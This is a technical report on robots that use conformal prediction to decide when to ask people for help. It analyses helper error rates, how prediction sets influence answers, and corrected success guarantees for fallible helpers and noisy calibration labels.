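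A helper's job title may be a poor guide to what they know. Fong and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort their users into novices and experts, and adapted the robot's dialogue to each group. An engineering student still remarked that people would need to know something about robotics to answer the questions. The researchers saw little difference in performance between the two groups, although with eight users they could have missed a large one. In Ekpo and colleagues' game, 65% of the participants who named a field worked or studied in computing, engineering or robotics, but they could not have known from this background what a Vornak looked like. It makes more sense to match a question to what the person can see and which words they know.

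### Telling people what the robot thinks

When a robot asks a factual question, it can also describe its surroundings, give its best guess, say how unsure it is, and report what its sensors detect. A lost robot might say, "I'm next to a lift, and my sensors show a wide corridor. I think this is the third floor, but I'm not sure. Which floor is it?" Designers should test several combinations on real helpers, because even specialists in human-robot interaction have misjudged which one produces the most accurate answers.

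The robot's guess is the part of a help request most likely to do harm. It shows what kind of answer the robot needs, but it may also lead an unsure person to agree. One experiment suggests that people resist false suggestions better when they come from a robot than from a person. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* reports that interviewers asked witnesses questions that mentioned objects they had not seen. Human interviewers reduced the accuracy of the witnesses' recall by 40% compared with people who had received no false information. When a small humanoid robot used the same script, accuracy did not fall.

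The result surprised the researchers, and it may not apply to help requests. The witnesses had seen the scene, so they could compare the robot's suggestion with their own memory. A bystander who isn't sure which floor they are on has more reason to accept the robot's guess. If people do tend to ignore a robot's suggestions, they will also benefit less from a correct guess.

Small children's answers to yes/no questions can be unreliable. In *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2013), three-year-olds tended to answer "yes" in nearly every condition. Four-year-olds did so only with a live human interviewer, and they tended to say "no" when an interviewer asked about unfamiliar objects by video. A household robot that asks a three-year-old whose cup it is holding therefore learns very little from a "yes". It could instead hold up two cups and ask the child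 to point, although children may have habits there too, such as choosing the nearest cup.

A designer can test whether a robot's guess sways adults by comparing their error rates when the guess is right and when it is wrong. Suppose that people give 2% wrong answers when the guess is right and 14% when it is wrong, and that the guess is right for 70% of questions. The overall error rate is 5.6% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 14%). If people make 6% errors without a guess, adding one looks like a small improvement. But three-quarters of the remaining errors occur when the guess is wrong, which is when the robot most needs correction.

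### Choosing from a prediction set

A robot that uses conformal prediction can base its question on a prediction set, which suggests several answers at once. The set could remind a person of options they would have overlooked, or mislead them by leaving out the right one. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) examine how useful these sets are to people such as a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. They accept that a set can focus the doctor's attention on a few plausible conditions. Without it, the conditions that come to mind might depend on which patients the doctor has seen lately. But they call the value of prediction sets for human decisions "elusive", because people can't tell from a coverage guarantee how to choose from the set.

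A set does not show how credible each option is. In the first section's worked example, the robot kept two options, which its model gave probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30. A person who sees only the set would assume they are equally credible. Showing the model's raw probabilities as well would help only if they were reliable.

People can also misunderstand the coverage rate. It is an average over many cases, but Hullman and colleagues point out that even published research sometimes treats it as the chance that one particular set contains the right answer. The difference matters for a robot because people see only the sets with several options. Suppose overall coverage is 90% and the robot asks for help on 30% of decisions. If 94% of the single options it acts on are correct, only about 81% of the sets it shows people contain the right answer, because (0.90 − 0.70 × 0.94)/0.30 = 0.807. A screen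 that tells people "there is a 90% chance that the right answer is listed" would overstate the chance for the questions they see.

Whether a list of options helps depends largely on how the person would have answered without it. In an invented example, a robot asks 100 questions, and the list includes the right option for 90 of them.

| | User choosing their own mug | Bystander naming the right storeroom |
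|---|---|---|
| Right answers to an open question | 97 | 70 |
| Right choices when the list contains the answer (90 cases) | 89 | 80 |
| Right answers when the list lacks it (10 cases) | 6 | 1 |
| Right answers with the list, in total | 95 | 81 |

The user already knows the answer, so the list helps them little and can distract them when it is incomplete. The bystander recognises the right name more easily than they recall it, so they gain 11 answers with the list, even though they almost never notice when the right name is missing. A designer could therefore show lists to helpers who need reminding and ask users open questions about their wishes. But open questions take people longer to answer, and the robot has to interpret the replies.

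A list can also change what a person is trying to do. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that prediction sets are best suited to cautious people, who want the least bad result if they are wrong. Suppose a robot asks a house guest whether the owner meant the plastic bowl or the metal one. A guest who doesn't know would sensibly pick the plastic one, since it won't damage the microwave. If the robot records this as the owner's wish and learns from it, it will draw the wrong conclusion. It could prevent this by asking separately what the owner wanted and what would be safe.

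The order of the options may also affect people's answers. If the robot always lists its highest-ranked option first, people in a hurry may choose it because of its position, and shuffling the options would remove this bias. Ren and colleagues' proof for tasks with several steps still requires the highest-ranked acceptable option to be chosen, so the robot could let people tick every option they would accept and then pick the highest-ranked of these itself.

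### "None of these" and "I don't know"

When the right option is missing from a list, the correct answer is "none of these". KnowNo relies on the person to notice that the option is missing and halt the robot. A designer can measure how well people do this by including some questions with the right option removed. If people choose "none of these" in 12 of 20 such questions, they chose a wrong option in the other eight. Comparing this result with their answers to an open question would show how many of the eight errors the list caused.

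When someone answers "none of these", the robot should respond with something useful, such as an open follow-up question. If it just repeats the original question, people will learn to pick the nearest option to end the exchange, as the two users did with the temperature limit.

An "I don't know" button works differently because it lets people avoid guessing. Suppose a robot asks 100 people to choose from three options. Eighty of them know the answer, and 98% of these choose correctly. The other 20 guess, and a third of them are right. Without the button, about 15 of the 100 answers are wrong (1.6 + 13.3). If 15 of the 20 guessers use the button, the robot gets 85 answers, of which about five are wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to 6%, but the robot has to find another source for the 15 missing answers.

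This trade-off is usually worthwhile, because the robot can still register its problem as unsolved. Kwon and colleagues' simulations support this, as "I don't know" did much less damage than wrong answers. However, people can also press the "I don't know" button because they are unwilling to help, and some strangers may have said the same words for that reason when Liang and colleagues' robot asked them for directions. A separate "not now" button would let busy people decline honestly and make the record of what people know more accurate.

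Neither button helps with people who are wrong but confident. Someone who has mixed up two storerooms will not press "I don't know", and reducing guessing won't change their answer. To find these errors, a designer needs questions with known answers.

### Estimating the helper error rate

The following procedure gives an estimate of η for a particular robot and its helpers.

1. Collect situations in which the robot would ask. Run its planner on recorded cases and keep only those that lead to a question.

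2. Establish the right answers without using the helpers. For facts, have two people inspect the place independently. For wishes, have users write down exactly what they want before they give the robot a vague instruction.

3. Plant these questions among ordinary ones. Use the same wording, screen and time pressure, and count the planted questions towards each person's limit.

4. Sort the results into right, wrong, ambiguous, "I don't know" and no answer. If the robot acts on an ambiguous reply and gets it wrong, count it as wrong.

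5. Check a random sample of answers to real questions as well. If the errors are more frequent there, the planted questions were too easy or people recognised them as tests.

The first step matters because robots mostly ask about hard cases, where people also make more mistakes. Suppose a robot faces 800 clear decisions and 200 unclear ones, and people would get 1% of the clear ones and 10% of the unclear ones wrong. They would get 2.8% of all 1,000 decisions wrong. But if the robot asks about 20 clear decisions and 180 unclear ones, it will get about 18 wrong answers to 200 questions, so η is 9.1%. A designer who tested people on a random sample of decisions would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about three.

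The Brown Daily Herald's *human robots lab advances robots fetching ability* (2017) describes a robot that works out which item a person wants and asks when it is unsure. The robot identified the right item in 97.9% of cases when identical items were far apart and in 88.4% when they were close together, so asking did not make the hard cases as reliable as the easy ones. These figures are only weak evidence about people because they combine the robot's errors with those of its users.

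Suppose, then, that the procedure produces 150 questions with 120 answers, of which six are wrong. Another 18 people say "I don't know" and 12 do not reply. The estimate of η is 6/120, or 5%. Dividing by all 150 questions would give 4% and make the answers look more reliable than they are. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey separate the two measures in the same way. They define availability as the chance that a person answers at all, and accuracy as the share of correct answers among those given. (They use the symbol η for accuracy, the opposite of its meaning here.)

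An estimate from 120 answers is imprecise, so a designer should report an interval. The Wilson interval, which Ekpo and colleagues use for their success rates, works well when errors are rare. With p as the observed error rate, n as the number of answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.05 and n = 120, this gives 2.3% to 10.5%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.1% to 8.9%, which is too optimistic at the upper end. The upper end matters most here because a designer who wants a cautious estimate of the success rate should plan for roughly one wrong answer in 10 rather than one in 20.

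Narrowing the interval takes many more answers. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a designer needs about 460 answers. Showing only that the rate is below 5% can take fewer, since 59 answers with no errors are enough for 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that each answer is independent, which is doubtful when the same people answer several questions. If 12 people give ten answers each, one person who has misunderstood the task could account for all six errors. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per person and r measures how similar one person's answers are. With m = 10 and r = 0.2, the 120 answers carry about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 16%. Asking 60 people two questions each is therefore better than asking 12 people ten each.

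Ekpo and colleagues' conclusion about informed listeners depends on how they grouped the outcomes. When they compared outcomes request by request, the advantage of informed listeners was highly significant (p < 0.0001). The evidence was weaker but still significant when they kept each listener's trials together (p = 0.011), and the difference was no longer significant when they compared one overall success rate per listener (p = 0.076).

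The overall error rate may also hide large differences between helpers. If one of two operators errs on 1% of questions and the other on 9%, a designer who knows only the 5% average can't send the difficult questions to the better one. But estimating a rate for each person takes a long time, and planted questions use up some of the time and patience people have for real ones.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey propose a way for a robot to learn each person's accuracy without asking questions whose answers it already knows. The robot keeps a probability for each of its possible locations. When someone tells the robot where it is, it adjusts its estimate of that person's accuracy according to how well the answer fits these probabilities. It also learns how often each person is available. In one simulation with two helpers who always answered correctly, the robot estimated their availability at 67%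 and 41%, against true values of 70% and 40%. In another, it learned accuracy and availability at the same time.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran the first simulation 5,000 times, far more than most office workers would tolerate. The method also relies on the robot's own beliefs to rate people, so a robot that is confident but wrong about its location would lower its estimate of a person who corrects it. Planted questions avoid this problem because their right answers are known independently of the robot. A designer could use them to set the first estimates and let the robot refine these as it works.

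An estimate of each helper's error rate also lets the robot decide whether to ask that person. In the test problem that Rosenthal and colleagues used, the robot gains 10 points if it reaches the right place, loses 10 if it reaches the wrong one, and loses 1 point for each answer it receives. On its own, it can guess correctly between two places 75% of the time, which earns 5 points on average. If it follows a helper who is right with probability c, and whose wrong answers always name the other place, it earns 20c − 11 on average. Asking therefore earns more than guessing only if the helper's error rate is below 20%. The helpers with six errors in 120 answers would meet this threshold even at the upper end of the wider interval. If the robot could guess correctly 90% of the time, the helper's error rate would have to be below 5%, and the data would not be enough to decide whether the robot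 should ask.

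## Recalculating the success guarantee for a helper who makes mistakes

A designer who has an estimate of the helper error rate η can correct a robot's guaranteed success rate. Wrong answers don't affect coverage, because the robot builds its prediction set before anyone answers. But a helper can pick a wrong option even when the set contains the right one, so the task success rate that Ren and colleagues derive from coverage no longer holds.

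The corrected bounds derived here rely on one elementary rule: the chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. They also assume that every question gets an answer, an assumption that "Planning for late and missing answers" drops.

### A single decision

A task with one planning step can fail in two ways. The prediction set may lack the right option, which happens in at most a share ε of cases. Or the robot may ask for help and get a wrong answer, which happens in a share aη of cases, where a is the ask rate. Therefore

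success ≥ 1 − ε − aη.

If ε is 0.10, the robot asks on 30% of decisions (a = 0.30) and 5% of the answers are wrong (η = 0.05), it succeeds in at least 88.5% of cases. If no answers are wrong, the guarantee is the original 90%. A designer who hasn't measured the ask rate can set a to 1, its highest possible value, and guarantee 85% with the same 5% error rate.

The bound holds even if a helper's errors are correlated with the robot's. People may well struggle with the same cases as the robot, but η already reflects this because it covers only the questions the robot asks. Like coverage, the bound is still an average over cases.

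The true success rate can be higher than the bound, because the bound counts every incomplete set as a failure. If an incomplete set has several options, the robot asks for help, and the helper may say "none of these" and name the right action. In the previous section's example, the robot asked for help on 30% of decisions. The right option was missing in 10% of decisions, made up of 4.2% where the robot acted alone and 5.8% where it asked. Suppose that helpers name the right action for 60% of the incomplete sets they see and choose wrongly from 5% of the complete ones. The robot then succeeds in 92.3% of decisions. The helpers' overall error rate, η, is 11.8%, because the other 40% of the incomplete sets they see also lead to wrong answers. With that η, the bound is only 86.5%.

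If the person could only halt the robot, as in Ren and colleagues' basic procedure, the success rate in the example would fall to 88.8%, but the robot would stop instead of doing the wrong thing. For a robot that handles hot pans, avoiding wrong actions may matter more than the success rate.

Letting people reject the whole list can also reduce accuracy. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people labelled images with the help of prediction sets. Across 194,407 answers, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also choose a label outside it. In the robot example, "none of these" adds about 3.5 percentage points of success, but this gain disappears if people wrongly reject about 15% of the complete lists. Users asked about their own wishes will probably reject complete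 lists less often than strangers labelling images, but a designer should measure both kinds of error before relying on the gain.

### Several questions in one task

For longer tasks, a simple and cautious approach is to count a task as failed at its first wrong answer. Ren and colleagues' calibration ensures that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every set along the correct course of a task contains the right option. In such a task, only a wrong answer can lead the robot astray. If the robot asks E[Q] questions per task on average, the expected number of wrong answers is η × E[Q]. The chance of at least one wrong answer can't exceed the expected number, so

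success ≥ 1 − ε − η × E[Q].

The calibration sequences follow the correct course, so the designer can count the questions on them. In this formula, η is the error rate among questions up to and including the first mistake in each task.

Ren and colleagues' food-sorting robot had three items to sort. If each item takes one planning step, the robot's ask rate of 58% means 1.74 questions per task. Its guaranteed success rate of 75% would fall to 66% with a helper who gets 5% of questions wrong, and to 49% with one who gets 15% wrong. The latter is not far above the 41% it achieved without help.

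This bound becomes very loose when a task involves many questions. With 20 questions and a 5% error rate, the guaranteed success rate is zero, although a helper whose errors are independent would answer all 20 correctly 36% of the time. Errors clustered in a few tasks also ruin fewer tasks than the same number spread evenly, because several errors in one task cause only one failure.

The count stops at the first wrong answer because coverage may not hold afterwards. Suppose a person mistakenly tells the robot to put a doughnut in the fruit bin. The next camera image shows a doughnut among the fruit, a scene that no calibration sequence included. The right action may now be to take the doughnut out, and the planner may give that option a low score or fail to list it.

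Some tasks can still succeed after a helper's mistake. A robot that has fetched the wrong mug, for example, can usually go back for the right one. The bound ignores such recoveries. To include them in a guarantee, a designer would have to calibrate on complete tasks in which real helpers make mistakes, much as Liu and colleagues did with an imperfect software expert.

### When asking more lowers the guarantee

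With a perfect helper, lowering the miss rate always raises the guaranteed success rate. It also makes the robot ask more questions because, as *CoFineLLM* notes, a higher guaranteed success rate makes the prediction sets larger. Each extra question gives a fallible helper another chance to answer wrongly. The table applies the one-step bound to four invented settings of the same robot.

| Miss rate ε | Ask rate a | Guaranteed success, perfect helper | Guaranteed success, η = 5% | Guaranteed success, η = 15% |
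|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 80% | 79.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 90% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 95% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 99% | 94.8% | 86.3% |

If the helper gets 5% of questions wrong, the strictest setting is still the best. At an error rate of 15%, the guarantee peaks at ε = 0.05. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces missing options by four percentage points but adds questions on 35% of decisions. This improves the guarantee only if the helper gets fewer than 11.4% of questions wrong (0.04 divided by 0.35). In general, a stricter setting improves the guarantee only if the helper's error rate, η, is below the reduction in ε divided by the increase in a, assuming η is the same at both settings.

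In long missions, even a good operator may make too many mistakes for a stricter target to improve the guarantee. The multi-robot planner built by Wang and colleagues asked for help on 4.4% of decisions when its target was 90%, and on 8.1% when its target was 95%. If these rates held in a mission of 100 decisions, an operator who got 5% of questions wrong would reduce the guarantee from 90% to 68% at the first target and from 95% to 54.5% at the second. The stricter target would give the better guarantee only if the operator got fewer than about 1.4% of questions wrong.

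Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a similar peak in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* when they simulated experts who classify items by choosing from prediction sets. The experts' success rose with the miss rate up to a point and then fell. More accurate experts did best with a lower miss rate and larger sets, as the formula for robots would suggest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that simulated experts in some tests were less accurate with the sets that had higher coverage. A designer who compares two planners by coverage alone may therefore choose the one that leads to more failed tasks.

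### Choosing a miss rate for a target

To choose ε, a designer can measure the ask rate at a few candidate values on recorded cases. These cases don't need labels, because the robot decides whether to ask based only on how many options are in the set. The designer then calculates ε + aη for each candidate and keeps those for which the sum doesn't exceed the acceptable failure rate. Of these, the one with the lowest ask rate takes the least of people's time.

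If the target is 90% success and η is 5%, the last two settings in the table both reach it. The designer should choose ε = 0.05, since the robot then asks for help on 50% of decisions instead of 85%. The stricter setting would raise the guarantee by 2.3 percentage points, which may be worthwhile if mistakes are dangerous but probably isn't if the robot is tidying toys.

With η at 15%, the best guarantee among the four settings is 87.5%, short of the 90% target. Always asking would not solve this, because the robot could then succeed no more often than its helpers answer correctly, which is 85% of the time. The designer has to find more accurate helpers, improve the planner or lower the target. At ε = 0.01, the helpers would need an error rate of about 10.6% or less. A planner that asked on no more than a third of decisions at ε = 0.05 would reach 90% with η still at 15%.

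Straitouri and colleagues point out that the usual coverage guarantee requires the miss rate, ε, to be chosen independently of the calibration data, so trying several values on the same data can invalidate it. A designer can instead choose ε with one batch of cases and calibrate with another, or make the calibration stricter for each candidate value. Ren and colleagues accept a 1% chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set, so a designer with four candidates could allow 0.25% for each, and all four guarantees would hold together with 99% confidence.

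### Helpers who stop paying attention

A single error rate can hide two quite different kinds of mistake. Suppose that a helper pays attention to 90% of questions and gets 2% of those wrong. For the other 10%, they pick at random from three options, one of which is right. Their error rate is

η = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.085,

or about 8.5%. Almost four-fifths of these errors come from the tenth of questions that the helper doesn't read properly. If better wording halved the errors they make while paying attention, η would fall by only 0.9 percentage points. Raising their attention from 90% to 95% would lower it by more than three.

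The same helper's error rate also rises with the number of options, from 6.8% with two to 9.8% with five. A stricter miss rate can therefore raise η by enlarging the sets, even if the helper is just as attentive as before.

An inattentive helper may also approve whatever the robot lists first. If the robot's first choice is right for 60% of the questions it asks, this helper's η is 5.8% (0.018 + 0.1 × 0.4). This helper looks more accurate than one who guesses, but approvals given without attention add nothing, because the robot would have done the same without asking. The question still takes up the person's time and leaves a record that somebody checked the decision. If the helper's attention fell to 50%, they would be right on 79% of questions, and at zero attention on 60%, the same as the robot alone.

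Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials allow a rough estimate of this effect on a real planner. Its plans succeeded 87% of the time with accurate help and 62% of the time when it always took its first choice. If a helper approved the first choice without looking in a share r of trials, regardless of difficulty, the expected success rate would be about 87% − 25r percentage points. At r = 10% this is 84.5%, just below the robot's target of 85%. The robot would still be expected to meet its target if the helper approved without looking in up to about 8% of trials.

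### Error rates that rise with the number of questions

People who answer many questions may become tired or bored, so η may change as the robot asks more. Some models of human operators already include fatigue. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one for a surveillance drone, in which the operator's accuracy at steering the sensors depends on skill, workload and fatigue. The model tracks fatigue with a count that stops rising at a set limit.

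In a hypothetical case, helpers' error rate, η, is 2% plus 0.16 times the ask rate. A designer measures η at 10% while the robot is asking for help on half of its decisions, and assumes that η will stay at 10%. The table compares the bounds calculated under that assumption with the bounds calculated when η changes with the ask rate.

| Miss rate ε | Ask rate a | Actual η | Bound with actual η | Bound if η stayed at 10% |
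|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 4.4% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 6.8% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 15.6% | 85.7% | 90.5% |

The designer would see a small gain from the strictest setting and switch to it. The guarantee would then fall by more than four percentage points, because the robot would ask more questions and a larger share of the answers would be wrong.

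Larger sets can also raise the error rate. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compared people's answers from the image-labelling experiment across images of similar difficulty. When the set contained the right label, people were more accurate with smaller sets, unless the images were very easy. A robot's questions about everyday objects may be easy enough to avoid this effect, but a choice between five similar valves may not be.

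η might also fall, because at a strict setting the robot asks about cases in which it was already nearly sure, and many of these will be easy for people too. Since η could rise or fall, a designer considering a new ε should measure η again at that setting, with the number of questions that helpers would face in a normal day.

### When the error rate is uncertain

A guarantee based on the most likely value of η may be too optimistic. In the previous section's example, the estimate was 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 10.5%. At ε = 0.05 and an ask rate of 50%, the bound is 92.5% with the estimate but 89.75% with the upper limit. To meet a 90% target with the upper limit, a designer would have to use the strictest setting, which gives a bound of 90.1% and has the robot ask on 85% of decisions.

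More evidence about the helpers might make many of these questions unnecessary. If a larger test lowered the upper limit from 10.5% to 8%, the guarantee at ε = 0.05 would be 91%, and the robot could go back to asking for help on half of its decisions. But if the answers came from only a few people, the upper limit could be about 16%, and the best of the four settings would guarantee only 87%.

Ren and colleagues' calibration fails with a probability of 1%, and the upper end of a 95% interval is too low about 2.5% of the time. These probabilities add up, so the calibration and the upper limit both hold with a probability of at least about 96.5%. If the designer has also estimated the ask rate from a small sample, the upper limit of that estimate belongs in the formula too.

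*HARPS* (2021) gives some support for assuming the worse end of a range. It simulated a robot that uses a person's observations to try to capture a target. Both the person's accuracy and the accuracy the robot assumed varied from 30% to 95%, in 25 combinations with 50 trials each. The assumed accuracy had no clearly significant effect on its own, but a slightly pessimistic assumption seemed to work a little better. The case for caution is stronger for a guarantee than in this simulation, because an optimistic η makes the guarantee false even if the robot's behaviour doesn't change.

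### Published guarantees for fallible helpers

No published guarantee appears to cover a robot that uses conformal prediction to ask for help from a person who sometimes answers wrongly. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. Three years later, *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) still describes their threshold as "bounding the risk of task failure", with no allowance for a user who chooses wrongly. The same gap exists outside robotics. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which studies software that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, assumes that the reviewers are always right. It calls the extension to imperfect reviewers straightforward but leaves it to future work.

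Some experiments do include wrong answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), vision-language models try to diagnose why a robot's attempt failed, and can question a scripted stand-in for a person. The script names the true cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and otherwise gives an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here". If the unhelpful replies count as non-answers, η is 5.9%. The paper explains that with a perfect answerer, the experiment would have favoured dialogue by design. However, the script's errors don't depend on how the model words its question, so they can't represent a person who misunderstands the question. The results also don't amount to a guarantee.

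**Choosing from conformal sets.** The closest published result comes from Straitouri and colleagues, who studied classification, not robots. Their software shows an expert a prediction set for every case, and the expert must choose from it. A set with only one option leaves the expert no choice, so the outcome is the same as when a robot acts alone. The mathematics should therefore also apply to a robot with a single planning step whose helper must choose from the list.

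Their method predicts how often an expert will choose correctly from each set, based on the mistakes the expert makes without one. Suppose a person shown a jar of salt calls it salt 70% of the time, sugar 20% of the time and flour 5% of the time. If the set contains only salt and sugar, the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.70/0.90, or 78%. If it contains only salt and flour, the chance is 0.70/0.75, or 93%. A set without salt counts as a failure. Averaging these chances over a batch of labelled cases gives an estimate of the success rate, and a standard inequality gives a margin for sampling error.

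With 1,200 cases and 1,200 possible thresholds, the true success rate is at most about 6.5 percentage points below the estimate, with 95% confidence. An estimated success rate of 95% would support a guarantee of 88.5%. If the designer considered only four thresholds, the margin would shrink to about 4.3 points.

The margin doesn't cover mistakes in the model of the expert. The model assumes that removing an option from the list doesn't change people's relative preferences among the others, which experiments on choice have often contradicted. When Straitouri and colleagues simulated violations of this assumption, the simulated experts still benefited from the sets. In a test based on real people's mistakes with photographs, the predicted accuracy rose from 94.7% without sets to about 99% with them. But no real expert used the system, so these figures come from the same kind of model as the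 guarantee.

The later experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez does not use this model. Their software learns from people's actual answers which threshold works best. It assumes that anyone who picks the right option from a set would also have picked it from a smaller set that still contained it, so one answer provides evidence about several thresholds. The guarantee limits how much accuracy people lose while the software is learning, compared with using the best threshold, but it does not ensure that the best threshold reaches a particular success rate.

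*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reverses the roles by having a person propose a set of options, which the software then refines. This might suit a robot whose operator knows the site well, but it would require the operator's attention even for decisions the robot could make alone.

In research on learning to defer, software learns when to answer by itself and when to pass a case to an expert. The calculation includes human error from the start. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), for example, the system's loss includes any mistake made by the expert it chooses, which favors keeping a case when the available expert is likely to get it wrong.

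Most guarantees in this field are relative. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) prove that software which does well on a training objective will also come close to the best deferral rule. But if every expert is poor at a certain kind of case, the best rule will be poor at it too. A designer who has promised 90% success therefore can't tell from such a result whether the robot will achieve it.

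The margins can also be wide. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives a limit on how far a learned rule can fall short of the best one in a given collection. With two experts, 100 candidate rules, losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, its formula gives a margin of about 0.95 after 10,000 training cases, which is almost useless. After a million cases, the margin is about 0.11. Actual performance may be far better than these worst-case limits, but a household robot won't collect a million answers to guarantee the smaller margin.

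Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider software that must avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor, who may be imperfect, what to do. Under certain conditions, including that advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, the software's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while it asks less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model and has the same aim of doing nearly as well as the mentor.

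How much protection this offers depends on the mentor. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. A mentor who is safe 99.9% of the time at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and software that matches this mentor has a similar chance. The software in Plaut and colleagues' model never observes how risky an action was, so it can't detect the mentor's mistakes and will learn the habitual ones. Because the mentor follows a fixed policy, the model better describes someone with a consistent misunderstanding than someone whose attention varies.

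Roboticists have proved other kinds of guarantee for systems that involve a fallible person. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) combine a person's commands with those of an automatic controller, for instance in a wheelchair. They learn a model of the person's behaviour that includes random variation, and design the controller so that the combined behaviour meets a required probability of safety. The guarantee covers human error as far as the learned model describes it correctly. But the person steers continuously instead of answering questions, and the method doesn't use prediction sets.

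Planning methods can also treat answers as unreliable evidence. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes an early model that let a robot get complete and correct information from a human "oracle" for a penalty, and a later one that made the answers random. With the later model, a robot can weigh an answer against its own observations instead of simply obeying the helper. These planners optimize the expected result under the model, so they don't by themselves guarantee a success rate in the real world.

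**Combining a guarantee with a measured error rate.** An existing method can make the one-step bound tighter. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows how to set a threshold for a classifier that may decline to answer, so that its error rate among the cases it does answer stays below a chosen limit e, with high confidence. It says nothing about the cases that the classifier declines, but for a robot those are the questions whose error rate η the designer has measured. If the robot acts alone only above that threshold, then

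success ≥ 1 − (1 − a)e − aη,

provided that a right answer always gives the robot the right action. This formula doesn't count incomplete lists as failures in advance. In the earlier example, the robot was wrong in 6% of the cases in which it acted alone, asked on 30% of decisions and had an η of 11.8%. If 6% were the certified limit, the guarantee would be 92.3% instead of 86.5%. The designer would give up the promise about what each list contains, but would get a figure that depends directly on how often the robot and its helpers are wrong.

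## Allowing for wrong labels in the calibration data

Before a robot asks for help, its threshold is set using calibration cases in which a person has marked which option is correct. If some of those labels are wrong, the threshold will be wrong too, and the prediction sets may no longer contain the right option at the guaranteed rate.

### How far coverage can fall

Suppose that a share r of the labels is wrong, and imagine that the same person also labels the new case without the robot seeing the label. The new case is then of the same kind as the old ones, so its prediction set contains the label with probability at least 1 − ε. The set can lack the right option only if it lacks the label or the label is wrong. Therefore

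coverage of the right option ≥ 1 − ε − r.

With ε at 0.10 and 5% of the calibration labels wrong (r = 0.05), coverage is at least 85%. If the robot also asks for help on 30% of decisions (a = 0.30) and 5% of the answers it gets are wrong (η = 0.05), the guaranteed success rate for a single decision falls to 1 − ε − r − aη = 83.5%.

A designer can restore 90% coverage by calibrating at ε = 0.05, but this stops working once the share of wrong labels reaches 10%. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) give a correction of this kind in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, but their printed formula raises the miss rate where it should lower it. They doubt that the correction is very useful, because their measure of the noise is hard to estimate.

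The bound is often too pessimistic. If the model gives the right option a higher probability than the option wrongly labelled as correct, any set that contains the labelled option also contains the right one, so the error does not reduce coverage. The designer can replace r, the share of wrong labels, with the share of cases in which the label is wrong and the model also ranks the labelled option above the right one. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model does this in one fifth of those cases, the coverage guarantee falls from 90% to 89%.

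### Why random errors make a robot ask more

A person who presses the wrong key usually chooses an option to which the model assigns a low probability. That label gets a high score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets.

Suppose a robot has 400 calibration cases and ε is 0.10, so its threshold is the 361st smallest score. Suppose also that 20 labels (5%) are wrong and all score worse than the right ones, but the mislabelled cases are otherwise typical. The threshold then falls near the top of the scores for the 380 right labels. About 94.7% of right options score below it (0.90/0.95) instead of the intended 90%, so the robot is more cautious than its designer intended. In the previous section's table, a similar rise in coverage increased the ask rate from 30% to about 50%.

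If 48 labels (12%) are wrong, only 352 are right, and the 361st score belongs to a wrong label. If that score is 0.97, the robot keeps every option with a probability of 0.03 or more. In the first section's example, a robot whose model gave its top option a probability of 0.85 acted alone, but this robot would keep three options and ask. It would ask for help almost every time, so it could succeed only about as often as its helper answers correctly, even though nearly every set would contain the right option.

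Wrong labels cause more trouble on long tasks. Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by its least probable step, so one wrong label is enough to spoil the sequence. If 2% of labels are wrong at each step, independently of one another, 11.4% of six-step sequences contain at least one error. An error rate that seems low for single decisions can therefore make a robot with ε at 0.10 ask constantly on longer tasks.

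Einbinder and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, random label errors do not lower coverage. One theorem assumes that random options replace some of the labels and that the score is one minus the model's probability, as in KnowNo. It also requires the model's probabilities to match the noisy labels' distribution exactly, which no robot's language model will do. For another common score, which adds up the probabilities of the higher-ranked options, the model only has to rank the options correctly.

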